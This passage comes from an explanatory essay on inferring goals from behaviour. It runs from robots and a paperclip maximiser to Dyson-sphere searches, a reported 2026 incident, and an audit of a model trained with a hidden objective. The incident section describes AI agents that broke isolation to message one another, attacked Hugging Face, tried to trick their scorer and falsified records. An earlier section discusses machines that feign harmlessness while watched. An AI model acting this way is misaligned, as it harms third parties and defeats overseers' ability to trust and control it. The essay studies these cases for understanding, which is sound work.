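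The robot is now on row 3, but the same ten moves would also have been right for a robot heading to row 2 or row 1, so only its next command can distinguish these goals. A command to stay is eight times more likely from a robot that has reached its goal than from one still on its way. After three such commands, the odds against each of the other two squares are also 512 to 1.

Multiplying the odds assumes that the robot's mistakes are independent. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that its motor has just jammed and is driving it towards row 1 whatever its program commands. A jammed robot would be quite likely to make three moves in that direction even if its goal were row 9, so the odds fall from 512 to 1 to about 29 to 1. More moves in the same direction would add little evidence. The observer would learn more by lifting the robot to row 1 and checking whether it comes back.

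### What the alien would see

The maximiser's early actions, like the seven moves to the right, are consistent with many goals. Energy and raw material are instrumental goals for nearly any large project, so mines and solar collectors fit almost every final goal. If an alien observer has a list of a thousand possible goals, and 990 of them require solar collectors first, seeing collectors rules out only ten. Picking out one goal from the thousand takes about ten bits of information, and seeing the collectors provides about a seventieth of a bit.

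Finished paperclips would rule out many possible goals, but the machine might still be storing wire in a convenient shape, or making clips to trade with somebody else. The alien could test this as it would test the robot, by disturbing the machine. If the alien offered to swap a heap of clips for plain wire containing twice as much steel, a machine whose goal was to store wire would accept and keep the wire, while a paperclip maximiser would accept and bend the wire into more clips. The alien would learn even more from what the machine gives up at the end. If it finally melts down its own factories to make clips, the factories were a means of making clips.

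If factories double every year, a paperclip maximiser should build factories for as long as it can and make most of its paperclips near the end, because a tonne of factory left to grow for ten years becomes about a thousand tonnes that can be turned into paperclips. An alien that waited for an unmistakable heap of paperclips would therefore identify the goal only after the planets were gone.

A machine that expects observers could also mislead them. If it behaves exactly as a harmless machine would whenever somebody is watching, each observation is equally likely from either kind of machine, and even a thousand observations don't change the odds. The observer learns something only if the pretence sometimes fails. Suppose a deceptive machine has a one per cent chance of giving itself away each day. After 300 days without a slip, the odds have moved by a factor of about 20 in favour of the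 machine being harmless. To learn faster, the observer would have to watch in ways the machine doesn't expect, or offer it chances so useful to a deceptive machine that it would be unlikely to refuse them.

Pumo is therefore right that his alien could eventually infer the machine's goal, but too confident that it could do so early on. The alien would need a list of possible goals that includes paperclips, an assumption that the machine is competent, and enough time to see the machine act differently from how it would act if it had another goal on the list.

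### Heat from enclosed stars

Astronomers have looked for something like the maximiser's collectors. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested searching for civilisations that surround their stars to capture the light. The captured energy has to leave as heat, so a complete shell at Mercury's distance from the Sun would glow at about 630 kelvin, brightest in the infrared at a wavelength roughly nine times that of visible sunlight.

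Matías Suazo and colleagues reported the largest search of nearby stars in 2024, as part of Project Hephaistos. They combined visible and infrared measurements of about five million stars and looked for ones that were too faint in visible light and too bright in the infrared. Seven small red stars passed all their checks. Later that year, Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources very close to three of the seven, and suggested that the extra infrared came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. In 2025 they published sharper radio images of one of these sources, which looked like a distant galaxy with an active black hole. Some coincidences of this kind are to be expected in such a large sample. If a background galaxy makes only one star in 700,000 look as if it has a shell, about seven of the five million will look that way. As far as is publicly known, nobody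 has confirmed that any of the seven has an artificial shell.

Searches of whole galaxies have found nothing clear either. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies and found none that gave off more than 85% of its starlight as waste heat. So probably nothing has fully converted any of those galaxies, but the result is much weaker evidence about single stars. Suazo's search could detect collectors only if they covered at least about a tenth of a star. In the Mercury calculation, where the collectors' area doubles every eight months, they would go from covering a tenth of the star to covering all of it in a little over two years. The search would then miss the star, because a fully enclosed star gives off no visible light for comparison.

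Distant observers who confirmed a shell around a star would learn only how much energy its builders used, not what they used it for. A shell that powered paperclip factories would give off the same heat as one that powered hospitals or computers.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Investigators faced the same question with real machines after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had given many thousands of AI agents a computer security test and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 had gone on to attack Hugging Face. From outside, it looked as though they might simply be stealing the answers to the test.

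Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of single agents at work, including each agent's written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They concluded that the agents' main goal was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved in the intended way.

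To study motives, the investigators had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
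| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have had both of the top two motives, so these counts can't show which one mattered more. When the labelling agents had to name a main motive, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators thought these two were often hard to tell apart.

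Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce an answer that would have passed, yet they kept looking for ways round the scorer for days. They did so because they believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. An observer who saw only their behaviour and assumed they knew how the scoring worked would have concluded that they didn't want to pass. Dennett's stance requires the observer to get a system's beliefs right as well as its desires, and here only the agents' written reasoning revealed their beliefs.

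The reason for the agents' interest in the scorer is less clear. An investigator's essay about the case was reposted from Planned Obsolescence to the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task. That fits most of what they did, but it fits less well with agents that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Some of those agents thought they had little chance of passing anyway, so they may have given up almost nothing. One OpenAI researcher also mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which METR did not investigate.

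METR acknowledges that its account is uncertain. Nobody had time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI model that did most of the analysis, also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have spotted any. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records. The falsified entries the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and they might have missed more skilful forgeries. The agents' reasoning is probably better evidence, because they didn't seem to expect the scorer to read it, but it could still leave out part of what made them act.

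The investigators also couldn't run the most useful experiment, which was to put the attackers in the same position again and change one thing, because OpenAI had shut down the research model behind about 95% of them. If agents that knew the scorer would never read their records had left Hugging Face alone, that would have been strong evidence for METR's account. The closest case in the records is one leading agent that hoped the attack would give it access to its own test. It seemed to lose interest when others found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

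### Looking inside the model

Examining a model's internal workings can provide evidence that its behaviour doesn't. If an engineer changes the mark stored in the grid robot that has a map, and the robot drives to the new square, she knows it isn't just making fixed moves. She still can't tell whether it seeks a high score or avoids a low one, because that depends on how she labels the numbers. Her choice of label doesn't change where the robot goes.

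Language models are much harder to read and alter, as Arghal and colleagues found with their grids. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in 2025 by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a more encouraging result. They trained a model to do whatever it believed automatic graders would reward, including odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The successful teams used several methods at once, so the result doesn't show how much access to the internals helped by itself. Marks and colleagues could check the teams' answers because they had planted the goal, but nobody can do that for a goal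 a model picked up by accident.
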